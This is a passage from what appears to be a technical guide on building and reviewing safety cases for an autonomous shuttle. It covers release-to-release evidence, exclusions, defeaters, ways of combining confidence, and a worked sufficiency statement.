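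### Counting the old runs towards release 4.3

Suppose the developer runs 300 new simulated encounters with release 4.3, in the proportions found in service, and sees no failures. Those runs alone show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100 encounters, at 95% confidence. The rest of the evidence for a lower rate has to come from the 1,200 runs of release 4.2.

Start with the most generous assumption, that release 4.3 is certainly no worse than release 4.2. If release 4.3 fails at a rate of p or more, then so does release 4.2, and the chance that both records are clean is at most

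(1 − p)³⁰⁰ × (1 − p)¹²⁰⁰ = (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰.

Setting this to 5% gives a limit of about 1 in 500, so the shuttle's old runs would not support a claim of 1 in 1,000 even if every one counted in full. No argument about the detector change can make that record sufficient, because it was already too short before the change.

In practice nobody can be certain that a change did no harm. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, used conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier, to work out what this doubt costs. Their assessor believes, with some probability φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one whatever the old one's true failure rate. They call this "unconditional improvement". As the number of clean runs of release 4.2 grows without limit, the worst-case odds that release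 4.3 meets its limit approach

φ / (1 − φ) × (0.9999 / 0.999)ⁿ,

where n is the number of clean runs of release 4.3. This is the earlier formula for a single release, with φ in place of the prior confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Confidence that release 4.3 is no worse (φ) | Confidence in the limit after 300 clean runs, with unlimited clean runs of release 4.2 | Clean runs of release 4.3 needed for 95% |
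| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 57% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 84% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 92% | 830 |
| 95% | 96% | 0 |

These are the best cases, because the shuttle has only 1,200 old runs. More testing of release 4.2 can show that the release was safe, but not that the change was harmless. The value of φ therefore matters far more than the 300 new runs, which raise the third row's confidence from 90% to 92%.

The exact meaning of "no worse" also matters. Salako and colleagues studied a weaker belief, that a version developed in the new way will probably be no worse than one developed in the old way. Such a belief might come from general experience with better tools or training data. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident of this for release 4.3, and 90% confident that each release fails at most once in 10,000 encounters. Their formula then gives these results for the shuttle, each with 300 clean runs of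 release 4.3.

| Clean runs of release 4.2 | Worst-case confidence that release 4.3 meets its limit |
| --- | --- |
| 1,200 | 94% |
| 2,200 | 94%, the peak |
| 20,000 | 75% |

Under the weaker belief, failure-free operation of release 4.2 eventually lowers confidence in release 4.3. This belief allows that release 4.2 may be almost perfect while release 4.3 narrowly fails to meet the limit. The longer release 4.2 runs without a failure, the more plausible this becomes relative to both releases being merely good. Unconditional improvement rules out this effect because it holds however good release 4.2 was.

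Unconditional improvement is easiest to justify when the new version can fail only where the old one did. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can act on its own. Even then some doubt remains, since the addition might interfere with something. A retrained detector doesn't qualify, because it may miss people the old one found. The shuttle's developer could get closer to unconditional improvement by running both detectors and having the shuttle give way if either detects a pedestrian. The shuttle would then make more needless stops, and the developer would have to show that the extra computing does not delay braking. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that a developer may also change a vehicle to improve its performance, which gives no reason to expect better safety.

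The value of φ should come from experience with similar changes. If one of the team's last 20 retrained detectors made the shuttle worse, the observed success rate is 95%, but with so few cases the true share of harmful changes could be as high as 1 in 5. The count is also reliable only if someone tested all 20 detectors well enough to notice any harm. Salako and colleagues call it "unethical and dangerous" to choose whichever form of the belief gives the most favourable result.

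For a readiness review, Waymo also supplements tests of the new configuration with data from earlier approved configurations that "remain behaviorally relevant and in scope", for instance to look for regressions. Favarò and colleagues add that how much Waymo relies on each source can depend on the scope of the changes, and that a new set of sensors or a new base vehicle may lead to additional reviews. This is sensible, but whether old data is "behaviorally relevant" is a judgement, so a safety case that uses such data should explain why each set is still relevant.

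For release 4.3, the developer should run all 2,995 simulated encounters. If that is impossible, it could start with one or two shuttles and expand gradually, as described earlier. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) also propose this approach in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*.

### Records that belong to no single system

Developers often add up mileage from many releases. Suppose the shuttle's developer has tested ten releases for 300 encounters each, all without a failure. The total of 3,000 exceeds the required 2,995, but the latest release has completed only 300. If that release fails on average once in 200 encounters, five times its limit, and the earlier nine never fail, there is still a 22% chance that the combined record will contain no failures.

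The total is even less reliable if the developer removes failures it has since fixed but keeps the clean runs from the same releases, because every old release then contributes only successes. A reviewer should ask for the runs and failures of each release separately, including releases the developer considers obsolete.

A record from a different set of sensors can be harder to spot, because the software may be identical. The prototype that collected the evidence may have had three laser scanners, while the shuttles in service have one. The developer could replay the prototype's recordings without the data from two of the scanners, which would help if the remaining one has the same model, position and firmware as the one in service. Otherwise the developer needs new recordings. The reviewer can compare the parts list in the test report with a shuttle in the depot.

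Finally, a fix may go into service with almost no testing. Suppose the shuttle fails once in a later set of 1,200 encounters. An engineer adjusts a braking parameter and reruns that encounter, the shuttle passes, and the report lists 1,200 passes. But the old configuration passed 1,199 encounters and failed one, and the new configuration has passed only one. If the log records a checksum of the parameters with each encounter, the checksum for the rerun will differ from the others.

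## Recording exclusions, known limitations and remaining doubts

A reader who knows exactly which shuttle completed the tests still needs to know what the tests and the claim leave out. Putting all of this in one chapter headed "Limitations" mixes four things that affect the claim in different ways.

| | Example for the shuttle | Where to write it | What it does to the claim | Who must accept it |
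| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusion from the claim | Snow | In the claim's ODD | Narrows it | The town, which has no shuttle when it snows |
| Exclusion from the test | A child hidden by a van on a wet night, which none of the 1,200 runs included | Beside the record and under the claim | Leaves part of it unsupported | The assessor, who must agree that other evidence fills the gap |
| Known limitation of the system | The detector missed the pedestrian in 30 of 40 wet-night photographs | Under every claim that relies on the detector | Counts against it | The senior person responsible for safety, and the regulator |
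| Doubt about the evidence | Simulated pedestrians may not behave like the town's | At the record or step it challenges | Lowers confidence in it | An independent reviewer |

Exclusions and known limitations are easy to confuse. The claim covers wet nights, so the shuttle will run in night rain without evidence that it can do so safely. If the report says only "night rain: not tested", a reader may assume that the shuttle stays in the depot on wet nights. One fact can also belong in two rows. The 30 missed photographs reveal a weakness of the detector and cast doubt on the clean simulated runs, because the simulator may have given the detector unrealistically clear images.

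### An exclusion needs something to enforce it

Snow may start to fall halfway along a route, so the exclusion "no snow" works only if the shuttle or its staff notice snow and respond safely. The safety case needs evidence that they can do both. Staff could cancel the service when the forecast is bad, and a camera and a thermometer on the shuttle could detect snow that the forecast missed. The shuttle could then drive slowly to the next stop and let its passengers out. It would be driving in snow for those few minutes, so the case also needs a claim that this is safe.

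Suppose the shuttle recognises 95% of snowfalls in time and then safely reaches a stop in 98% of those. The exclusion holds in 0.95 × 0.98, or 93%, of snowfalls and fails in 7%. By the zero-failure formula, showing the recognition rate at 95% confidence takes 59 snowfalls without a miss, and showing the withdrawal rate takes 149 withdrawals without a failure. The developer can test part of the withdrawal on a dry day by sending the shuttle a false snow alert, but this doesn't test braking on a slippery road.

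A Waymo robotaxi on a higher-speed road "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the American road safety regulator. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. It followed an incident in San Antonio in April 2026, when an empty robotaxi drove into standing water at reduced speed. The Next Web (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service in that city in November after several vehicles caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Stopping is better than driving into deep water, but the vehicle should also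 get out of the way of traffic.

Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, relies on cameras, and a separate function is supposed to detect when glare or something in the air degrades their view and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents, one fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's own analysis suggested that a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, and was still requesting information in July 2026.

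Even a boundary marked by a sign needs enforcement. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes vehicles that drove past ramp-closure signs. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 after robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes.

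### Looking for reasons to doubt the case

The developer already knows about exclusions and known limitations, but finding the remaining doubts takes a deliberate search, to counter the confirmation bias mentioned earlier. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The inquiry found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and that writing the case had become a paperwork exercise.

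Eliminative argumentation reverses the task. Its users list the reasons why a claim might be false and try to remove them one by one. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon in 1620, and Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, adapted it for safety cases. They distinguish three kinds of defeater, or reason for doubt:

- A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to a claim. The shuttle might fail to detect children at night in the rain.
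- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust a record. The software in the simulator might not have been release 4.2.
- An undercutting defeater is a circumstance in which the record is accurate but the conclusion doesn't follow. The simulated pedestrians might wait at the kerb more patiently than the town's do.

Their worked example concerns the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that its markings are unambiguous, and the evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguity and logs that show no user errors. They identify six doubts and consider four answered. The other two are that the people in the trial or the conditions of use might not have been typical. They write the result as 4|6, read as "four out of six", and stress that it is not a fraction or a probability. In their view, a successful test means nothing until someone says which doubt it removes.

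The score would be easy to manipulate. A developer who added ninety trivial doubts and answered them all would raise the score from 4|6 to 94|96 without learning anything about the keypad. Goodenough and colleagues say that the total matters less than the doubts that remain, so a safety case should list those in full.

A defeater is more specific than an assurance deficit, the term introduced earlier for a gap in knowledge. If nobody has tested the shuttle with children at night in the rain, that is a deficit. A corresponding defeater is the claim that the shuttle doesn't detect children in those conditions, and a test can show whether it is true.

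In Assurance 2.0, the stricter method described earlier, anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even a doubt as vague as "something is wrong here". The developer then either dismisses the doubt or sharpens it into a defeater and investigates. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the challenged claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported during the investigation. If the investigation confirms the defeater, the developer has to change the argument, and possibly the system, unless the flaw is insignificant enough to accept. If it refutes the defeater, the record stays in the case so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer.

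Such a strict rule can cause difficulty once a system is in service. A new doubt about the shuttle in its third month would leave the top claim unsupported while the shuttle was still carrying passengers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI models, therefore recommends a quick process for investigating new doubts, starting with the most significant. The shuttle's developer should also decide beforehand which doubts would require taking the shuttle off the road during the investigation.

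### One doubt and its three possible ends

Suppose an engineer worries about rain at night. Stated more precisely, the doubt is that release 4.2 does not detect a child at a crossing on a wet night in time to give way safely. Wet nights account for 2% of the service's encounters, and a fifth of those involve a child, which gives about eight such encounters a day on average. If the shuttle failed in a quarter of them, it would use up its allowance of two failures a day.

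**Evidence may answer the doubt.** The 30 missed photographs suggest the engineer is right, but they don't settle the matter, because the shuttle captures many successive images of a child and also has a laser scanner. The developer could stage encounters on the track at night, in artificial rain, with a child-sized dummy. A single miss would confirm the doubt. If the shuttle instead gives way in 119 encounters without a failure, its failure rate in such encounters is below 1 in 40 at 95% confidence. Such encounters would then add at most 0.01% to the overall failure rate, a tenth of the limit. That result would still raise further doubts, such as whether the laser scanner responds to the dummy as it would to a child.

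The developer may narrow the claim, but not by excluding children, because the shuttle would have to detect the children it misses. It can exclude wet nights by withdrawing the shuttle when rain falls after dark. This needs the same kind of enforcement as the snow exclusion, and rain is far more common. The claim would cover 2% fewer encounters, and some people who would have taken the shuttle would walk home in the rain across the same crossings. The town has to accept these consequences, so the developer shouldn't decide alone.

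**Someone may accept a remaining doubt as residual risk.** Bloomfield and Rushby require the developer to consider how likely it is that the doubt has been wrongly dismissed as minor, together with the worst consequences if it has, and to show that the resulting risk is below a threshold. Children on wet nights make up only 0.4% of encounters, but that small share isn't a good enough reason to accept the risk, because the shuttle won't brake for a child it doesn't detect.

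A much narrower doubt might be acceptable. Suppose the shuttle passed all 119 track encounters, but with a dummy the height of a six-year-old, so it might not detect a shorter toddler as well. The shuttle detected the dummy at twice the distance it needed to stop, which leaves some margin. The town's log of 10,000 encounters contains no toddler crossing alone, so at 95% confidence this happens in fewer than 1 in 3,300 encounters. If it is no more common on wet nights than at other times, it happens on a wet night at most about four times a year, and probably far less often. The head of safety could accept this doubt for six months, sign the reasons, and require staff to review footage from wet nights. However, a smaller dummy would be cheap, and an assessor might fairly ask why the developer didn't buy one.

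Small residual risks can also add up. Bloomfield and Rushby sort risks by severity. A risk above the threshold doesn't count as residual, and the developer must remove or reduce it. Minor risks each fall below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it. In their example, ten warnings that a human has to check might be acceptable, but not a hundred. At the final assessment, only negligible risks and minor ones whose total is manageable may remain.

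### When to stop looking

The search for doubts could go on forever, because every answer to a doubt can itself be doubted. Diemert and colleagues accept that listing doubts only replaces one question with another: "Have all doubts been identified?" They say the developer should also argue that the list is complete, for example by citing experienced people and a systematic method, and should tell readers about the doubt that is left. They consider it impractical to demand that none remain.

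Goodenough and colleagues accept that doubts could in principle go on forever, but they stop looking for more when a claim is obvious enough that no further doubt is credible. Bloomfield and Rushby stop when the case is "indefeasible", meaning that the developer has considered and countered objections so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. Hawkins and colleagues match the effort to the risk.

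These rules are reasonable, but they all depend on the judgement of people who may have run out of ideas. The Nimrod's engineers would probably have said that no credible doubt remained. A partial check is to have two teams search separately and compare their lists, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose the first team finds 20 doubts about the shuttle, the second finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's doubts, so its 15 are perhaps 60% of all the doubts, which makes 25 in total. The teams have found 23, so about two are missing. If only five doubts had been on both lists, the estimate would be 60, and half would still be missing.

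The estimate is too low if the teams have the same blind spots, so a small overlap in their findings is a stronger reason to keep searching than a large overlap is to stop. At least one team should include people from outside the project. A checklist of known kinds of doubt can also help. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) sorted published doubts into seven categories, including logical fallacies, changes in the operating context and invalid evidence. They had only six safety arguments to study, and they warn that relying on existing literature may miss new kinds of problem.

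### Whether the search finds real faults

The most detailed trial concerns the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues used eliminative argumentation to write a case from public documents. This took 91.9 working days and produced 105 defeaters. Three senior CERN experts reviewed the case and confirmed all 102 defeaters that the team had classed as relevant, including ten that the public documents did not detail. They also identified six the team had missed: two it had dismissed as irrelevant, three it had written as ordinary claims and one it had not thought of. The team had found 102 of the 108 relevant defeaters, or 94%.

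This is encouraging, but the 94% counts only doubts that the team or the CERN reviewers noticed, so a doubt that both groups missed would not lower it. The ten were missing from public documents, but CERN's engineers may have known about them. The collider was a mature, well-documented system, and Viger and colleagues expect lower scores for less mature ones. Most of the team worked for a company that specialises in such cases, and the study did not compare the method with any other.

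Other evidence is weaker. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* reports favourably on asking engineers to argue that their system is unsafe, but the company is describing its own practice as a vendor. Viger and colleagues report from related work that engineers who used a language model to suggest defeaters raised a broader range of doubts, though a broader range may not contain more real faults. A more convincing trial would plant known faults in several safety cases and give only half the reviewers the method.

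### Warning signs in a list of limitations

A reviewer can often spot trouble without knowing much about the system, for example when a limitation isn't linked to any claim. If the laser scanner's shorter range in heavy rain is mentioned only in an appendix, and the claim about crossings covers wet weather without comment, someone reading the claim won't learn of the problem. To prevent this, *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form for each doubt that names the affected claim, the source of the doubt, the conditions in which it applies, the remedy and its limits, the residual risk and the current status. The sample card for a drone describes sensors that disagree in glare or partial cloud, so that the drone alternates between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The remedy doesn't fit every airframe, and the doubt is still marked open. Nobody has yet tested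 the cards in a user study.

A second sign is an exclusion that appears after a failure. Suppose the developer runs the full 2,995 encounters, 60 of them on wet nights, and sees two failures, both on wet nights. It removes wet nights from the claim, reports 2,935 encounters without a failure and needs only 60 more to pass. If the failures had happened on dry nights, it could have excluded those instead. Withdrawing the shuttle from wet nights may be the right precaution, as it was sensible for Waymo to tighten its weather limits after the flood. But the developer should keep the two failures in the safety case, explain their cause, show what enforces the new exclusion and test the narrower claim on fresh encounters.

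Generic caveats are the easiest to recognise. Gohar and colleagues found that several published doubts amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", which no test could answer. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes a study in which reviewers scored 171 AI-generated doubts, or defeaters. They gave each one 0, 1 or 2 points for stating what the flaw is, where it applies and why it matters, and only specific and reasonable answers earned 2. "Performance may be reduced in adverse weather" would score poorly. A caveat that would score well is "On wet nights the detector missed the pedestrian in 30 of 40 photographs, so the shuttle may brake too late at crossings", because the developer can see from it what to test next.

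A long, specific list of doubts can still mislead. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer lists many minor doubts but omits or misclassifies the serious ones. For the shuttle, a reviewer could start with the worst plausible injury at a crossing, work out which failures would have to occur to cause it, and check whether the list includes those failures.

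## Combining the evidence and writing the statement

The shuttle's developer now has three records relevant to the claim about crossings: the 1,200 simulated encounters, the 60 encounters on the track, and the detector's results on 20,000 photographs. Someone has to decide what they support together and write down that conclusion so that a sceptical reader can check it.

### When records add up

*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) separates alternative evidence from complementary evidence. Tests and a formal proof are alternatives if each supports the whole claim, so some confidence remains if one turns out to be worthless. Analyses of different hazards are complementary because each covers only part of the claim. In the shuttle's simulation report, the day runs and night runs are complementary, so if the night runs turn out to be invalid, more day runs can't replace them.

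Evidence can also form a chain. The simulation report counts towards the claim only if the software tested was release 4.2, the simulator is realistic, and the simulated scenes resemble the town's. Someone who is 90% confident in each link, given the ones before it, should be only 73% confident in the whole chain (0.9³).

The relationship between the records matters a great deal once people quantify it. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) applied seven formulas to three supporting claims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

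| How the three claims support the main one | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they depend on each other | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| All are needed, and each builds on the one before | Multiply the confidences, given the earlier claims | 76% |
| Each covers an equal part | Average | 85% |
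| They cover 50%, 30% and 20% | Weighted average | 87% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but they overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, and the doubts are independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

An author who picks the wrong row can turn a weak case into a nearly certain one without any new evidence.

### When records share a weakness

Suppose that the simulation report, taken by itself, would leave a 10% doubt about some claim, and that the track report would also leave 10%. If the doubts are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% remains, and confidence is 99%. But the developer picked the track encounters from the simulated ones, so both records depend on the same list of scenes. Suppose that 8 of the 10 percentage points come from the chance that this list omits a situation in which the shuttle fails. Neither test can remove that doubt. The other causes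 contribute about 2.2% to each record, so the doubt that remains is

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 8%.

Confidence is 92%, which leaves 8% doubt, eight times the 1% given by the calculation that assumed independence. Ten such records would still leave 8% doubt, whereas multiplying their individual doubts would give one in ten billion.

Often nobody knows how much two records overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two claims held with 49% confidence each. If the claims are independent, the combined confidence is 74%, but if their overlap is unknown, it could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

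Labels can cause the same problem as scenes. If one team labelled both the detector's test photographs and the recorded drives, and overlooked people in dark clothing in both, then both records will overstate how well the detector works. The developer could also count the 60 track encounters twice, by using them both to test the shuttle and to check the simulator and then treating the two reports as independent.

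*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that, within a single record, wrongly assuming that the tests are independent is most harmful in the long, failure-free campaigns that look most impressive.

In *Algebraic Approach for Confidence Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Yamagata and Matsuno propose a check that needs no numbers. Under certain conditions, a second line of argument adds confidence if neither line's evidence contains all of the other's. They tried this on an argument that a computer simulation of tissue growth was realistic. Two of its three lines cited expert opinion, possibly from the same people, so one of them may have added nothing. The check is easy to apply but too lenient for the shuttle, because two different reports from one faulty simulator would pass it.

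### When one record caps the rest

The 60 matching track encounters are consistent with the simulator being wrong in up to 4.9% of encounters, and adding more clean simulator runs does not lower that figure. The track evidence therefore limits what the simulation can show about the real shuttle.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* grades robots from T0 to T5 and limits each robot's overall grade to that of its least supported safety-critical dimension. So strong evidence of capability can't make up for an uncontrolled physical risk.

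Averages don't follow this rule. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, three claims cover different hazards, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% and weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. The weighted average, 90.5%, is the right confidence if exactly one of the three situations will arise. But if the main claim is that the system copes with all three, confidence in it can't exceed 80%, the figure for the weakest claim. The shuttle's claim is an average over the town's encounters, but a separate claim that the limit holds in every condition would be only as strong as the evidence for wet nights.

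### Ways to express overall confidence

Most practitioners use **reasoned judgement**. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. All relied on review, 12 had used defeaters and 9 had used checklists. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of such methods. These critics doubted the results, found the inputs hard to choose, and worried about defending a figure such as 86% to a regulator. One said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". At least 12 of the 13 had never used such a method on a real system, so the interviews are better evidence of why people avoid these methods than of whether the methods work.

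A written judgement shows its reasons, but words can hide disagreement. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also mention the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers were seriously concerned about seals in cold weather.

**Graded scales** are a compromise. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) allows only "true", "false" and "uncertain". An assessor may choose "true" or "false" only if the evidence points clearly in one direction, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and its method is sound. If the justification for a step in the argument is uncertain or false, the conclusion is uncertain whatever the other evidence shows. In the paper's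 example, a program finds as many cracks in photographs as human experts do. But experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person, so the claim that the program matches a physical inspection stays uncertain. The shuttle's claim would also be uncertain, because nobody has shown that passes in the simulator carry over to the street. Hafver and colleagues have not tested the method on real cases, and it can't distinguish a nearly adequate case from a hopeless one.

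Certus is a method with a finer scale of nine levels, from "reject" to "certain". Its users write a rule for each step, such as giving a claim the lowest level among the items that support it.

**Subjective probability** expresses confidence as the assessor's estimate of the probability that the claim is true. It makes calculation easy, but a figure of 50% could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence.

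**Belief functions** separate those two situations. They divide opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 100%. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, compute the three from r observations in favour of a statement and s against it:

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

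The six clean wet-night runs give 75% belief that the shuttle gives way on a wet night, no disbelief and 25% uncertainty. The detector found the pedestrian in 10 of 40 wet-night photographs, which gives 24% belief that it will find one, 71% disbelief and 5% uncertainty. The 1,200 runs give 99.8% belief that the shuttle will give way in an encounter, which is easy to mistake for 99.8% belief that it meets its limit of 1 in 1,000.

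**Evidence networks** also record how the items depend on one another. Bloomfield and Rushby build a Bayesian network for software testing in which a single specification shapes both the software and the rule for deciding whether a test passes, so a mistake in the specification can make both wrong. With their invented figures, incorrect software passes its tests 33% of the time, or 13% if the developer first checks that the specification is suitable for deriving tests. The exercise still shows which improvement would help most. For the shuttle, a similar network would show that the simulation and track reports both depend on the same list of scenes.

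Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated that assessing a case with about 350 elements would take 13 hours with Certus, which they developed, 14 with a Bayesian network and 26 with a method based on belief functions. About 11 of the 13 hours are for rating the evidence, assuming five minutes per item. Five minutes may be enough to confirm that someone signed a document, but not to decide whether a simulator is realistic.

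### The NASA review and the replies

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve numerical methods. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then varied the inputs to see whether the answers still made sense. For nine of the twelve, they found a case with an implausible answer.

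One method, based on belief functions, rated an argument covering 21 hazards as 80% sufficient. Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence for one hazard with almost entirely unfavourable evidence, and the rating fell only to 77%. They then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what was known about it, and the rating fell to 8%. An engineer could therefore raise or lower the result by dividing the hazards differently.

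Another method, which used a Bayesian network, gave 89% confidence that a system was safe when confidence in the completeness of its hazard list was 85%. When confidence in the list was reduced to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only to 86%. A third method rated a hazard list partly by whether someone independent had checked it and whether there was information on the staff's competence. Two engineers known to be incompetent could earn a very high rating by checking each other's work, because a record of incompetence counts as information on competence.

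The evidence for the methods was thin. Most papers offered a worked example that gave a plausible answer. The only other evidence Graydon and Holloway found was one experiment with 31 master's students and one survey of 21 safety experts. They concluded that nobody had shown these uses of probability theory to be a sound basis for putting a critical system into service, not that the theory itself was wrong.

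Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids these results because reviewers calculate confidence only after searching for defeaters and deciding whether the argument is logically sound. A hazard list that people trust at 0.1% would never reach the calculation. They also multiply the result by confidence in the justification for each step, so in the hazard-list example their method gives 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and almost zero when it is 0.1%.

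Bloomfield and Rushby concede that one weak claim among many strong ones barely changes the result of their formulas, but they expect the logical review to catch the weak claim. The result also depends on how engineers divide the evidence, and this problem is harder to dismiss. Averaging one claim at 95% with another at 50% gives 72.5%. If an engineer splits the first claim into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one.

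This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it suggests that the calculation adds little. Reviewers who notice the weak claim don't need the calculation, and an average may hide the claim from those who miss it. Multiplying doubts also ignores the assessor's initial confidence. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 80% and would reach 90% on either of two independent records should reach about 95% on both, not the 99% that multiplying doubts gives. Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples but don't supply the trials that the NASA review asked for, such as a check that different assessors get similar results. They recommend the method only as an additional tool, mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence is worth its cost, and rough numbers may be good enough for that.

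Herd and colleagues go further and turn the whole argument into a "confidence network". They assign separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty to each claim, record and link, so the safety case's author has to defend every inference. In their example, every link has 95% belief, and the top claim gets only 86% even with complete belief in all the evidence. The remaining 14% is uncertainty from the links.

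The network has separate rules for independent and dependent evidence, but whoever writes the safety case must decide which applies. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that assessors often wrongly assume independence, such as when several measures use the same dataset or AI model. They leave treating dependence systematically to future work. Their example includes a branch with no evidence, which doesn't lower the result because they class it as extra support for a claim that another branch already supports. If the branch without evidence had been the only one about wet nights, classing it this way would have hidden a gap.

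### Why Waymo doesn't calculate a single figure

Waymo combines its twelve readiness criteria by judgement. Favarò and colleagues explain that a "fully quantitative aggregate roll-up of risks" from many different sources of harm is "not currently achievable". No single method covers everything with enough confidence. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learning components, likewise describes a single probability model for an entire system as often impractical and fragile.

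Waymo's criteria are hard to combine partly because they have no common unit. One measures collisions per million miles, for example, and another the number of overdue safety issues. The criteria also overlap. Waymo's review of pedestrians and cyclists draws on notable events from all the other criteria, so one near miss can affect several results. Adding the results as if they were independent would count that event more than once.

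Waymo's position seems right for now, but it makes the written explanation more important, because a reader can't repeat a judgement like a calculation and needs the author's reasons to check it. For the shuttle, the best approach is probably to give a statistical bound wherever the tests support one, and then explain what the bounds do and don't establish about its safety on the street.

### The shuttle's statement of sufficiency

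A poor statement of sufficiency might consist only of "1,200 tests passed." This is true, and because 1,200 is more than 1,000, a reader may assume that the test exceeded the requirement. But the statement leaves out what the result means for the claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) corrects a similar fault in an argument based on statistical testing.

The full statement for release 4.2 could read as follows.

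| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The shuttle fails to give way safely in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians at the town's unsignalled crossings, at 95% confidence, for 12 months or until the configuration changes. A failure means touching a pedestrian, passing within 1 metre of one, or making one stop or step back. |
| Records | A: 1,200 simulated encounters. B: 60 of these repeated on the track with a dummy. C: detector results on 20,000 photographs. A and B use the same list of scenes, so we do not treat them as independent. |
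| Configuration | The claim covers release 4.2 with the listed cameras, maps, settings and operating procedures. Report A identifies only the release number. We have not yet matched the checksums. |
| ODD and coverage | Town centre, up to 30 km/h, day and night, dry and wet. Report A has 930 runs on dry days, 210 on wet days, 54 on dry nights and 6 on wet nights. None has a child hidden by a van on a wet night. |
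| Threshold and its source | 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. We chose it because failures to give way are common enough to count. A separate claim limits contacts and their speed. We have not shown that a shuttle which meets this limit is as safe as a competent and careful driver. |
| Result, with bound | A: no failures, so at most 1 in 400 for the mix of conditions tested, or 1 in 127 for the town's mix if we assume nothing about how conditions relate. B: no failures, so at most about 1 in 20. Each bound has 95% confidence. C: 130 pedestrians missed. |
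| Validity of the test environment | Simulator and track agreed in all 60 pairs, so the simulator may wrongly report a pass in up to 4.9% of encounters. No pair included a failure. The dummy can't react to the shuttle, and nobody has compared the simulated pedestrians with the town's. |
| Exclusions | Snow. Staff check the forecast, and a camera and thermometer detect unexpected snow. We have not tested whether this works. |
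| Known limitations | The detector missed the pedestrian in 30 of 40 wet-night photographs. |
| Open doubts | Does the simulator give the detector unrealistically clear images? Did the testers start more than 1,200 runs? Did we set the limit before seeing the results? How does the shuttle behave in the 1.5% of encounters that fit no listed type? |
| Conclusion | **The evidence does not support 1 in 1,000.** It supports a weaker claim: on the track, in conditions like those sampled, the shuttle touches the dummy or passes within 1 metre of it in at most about 1 in 20 encounters, at 95% confidence. |
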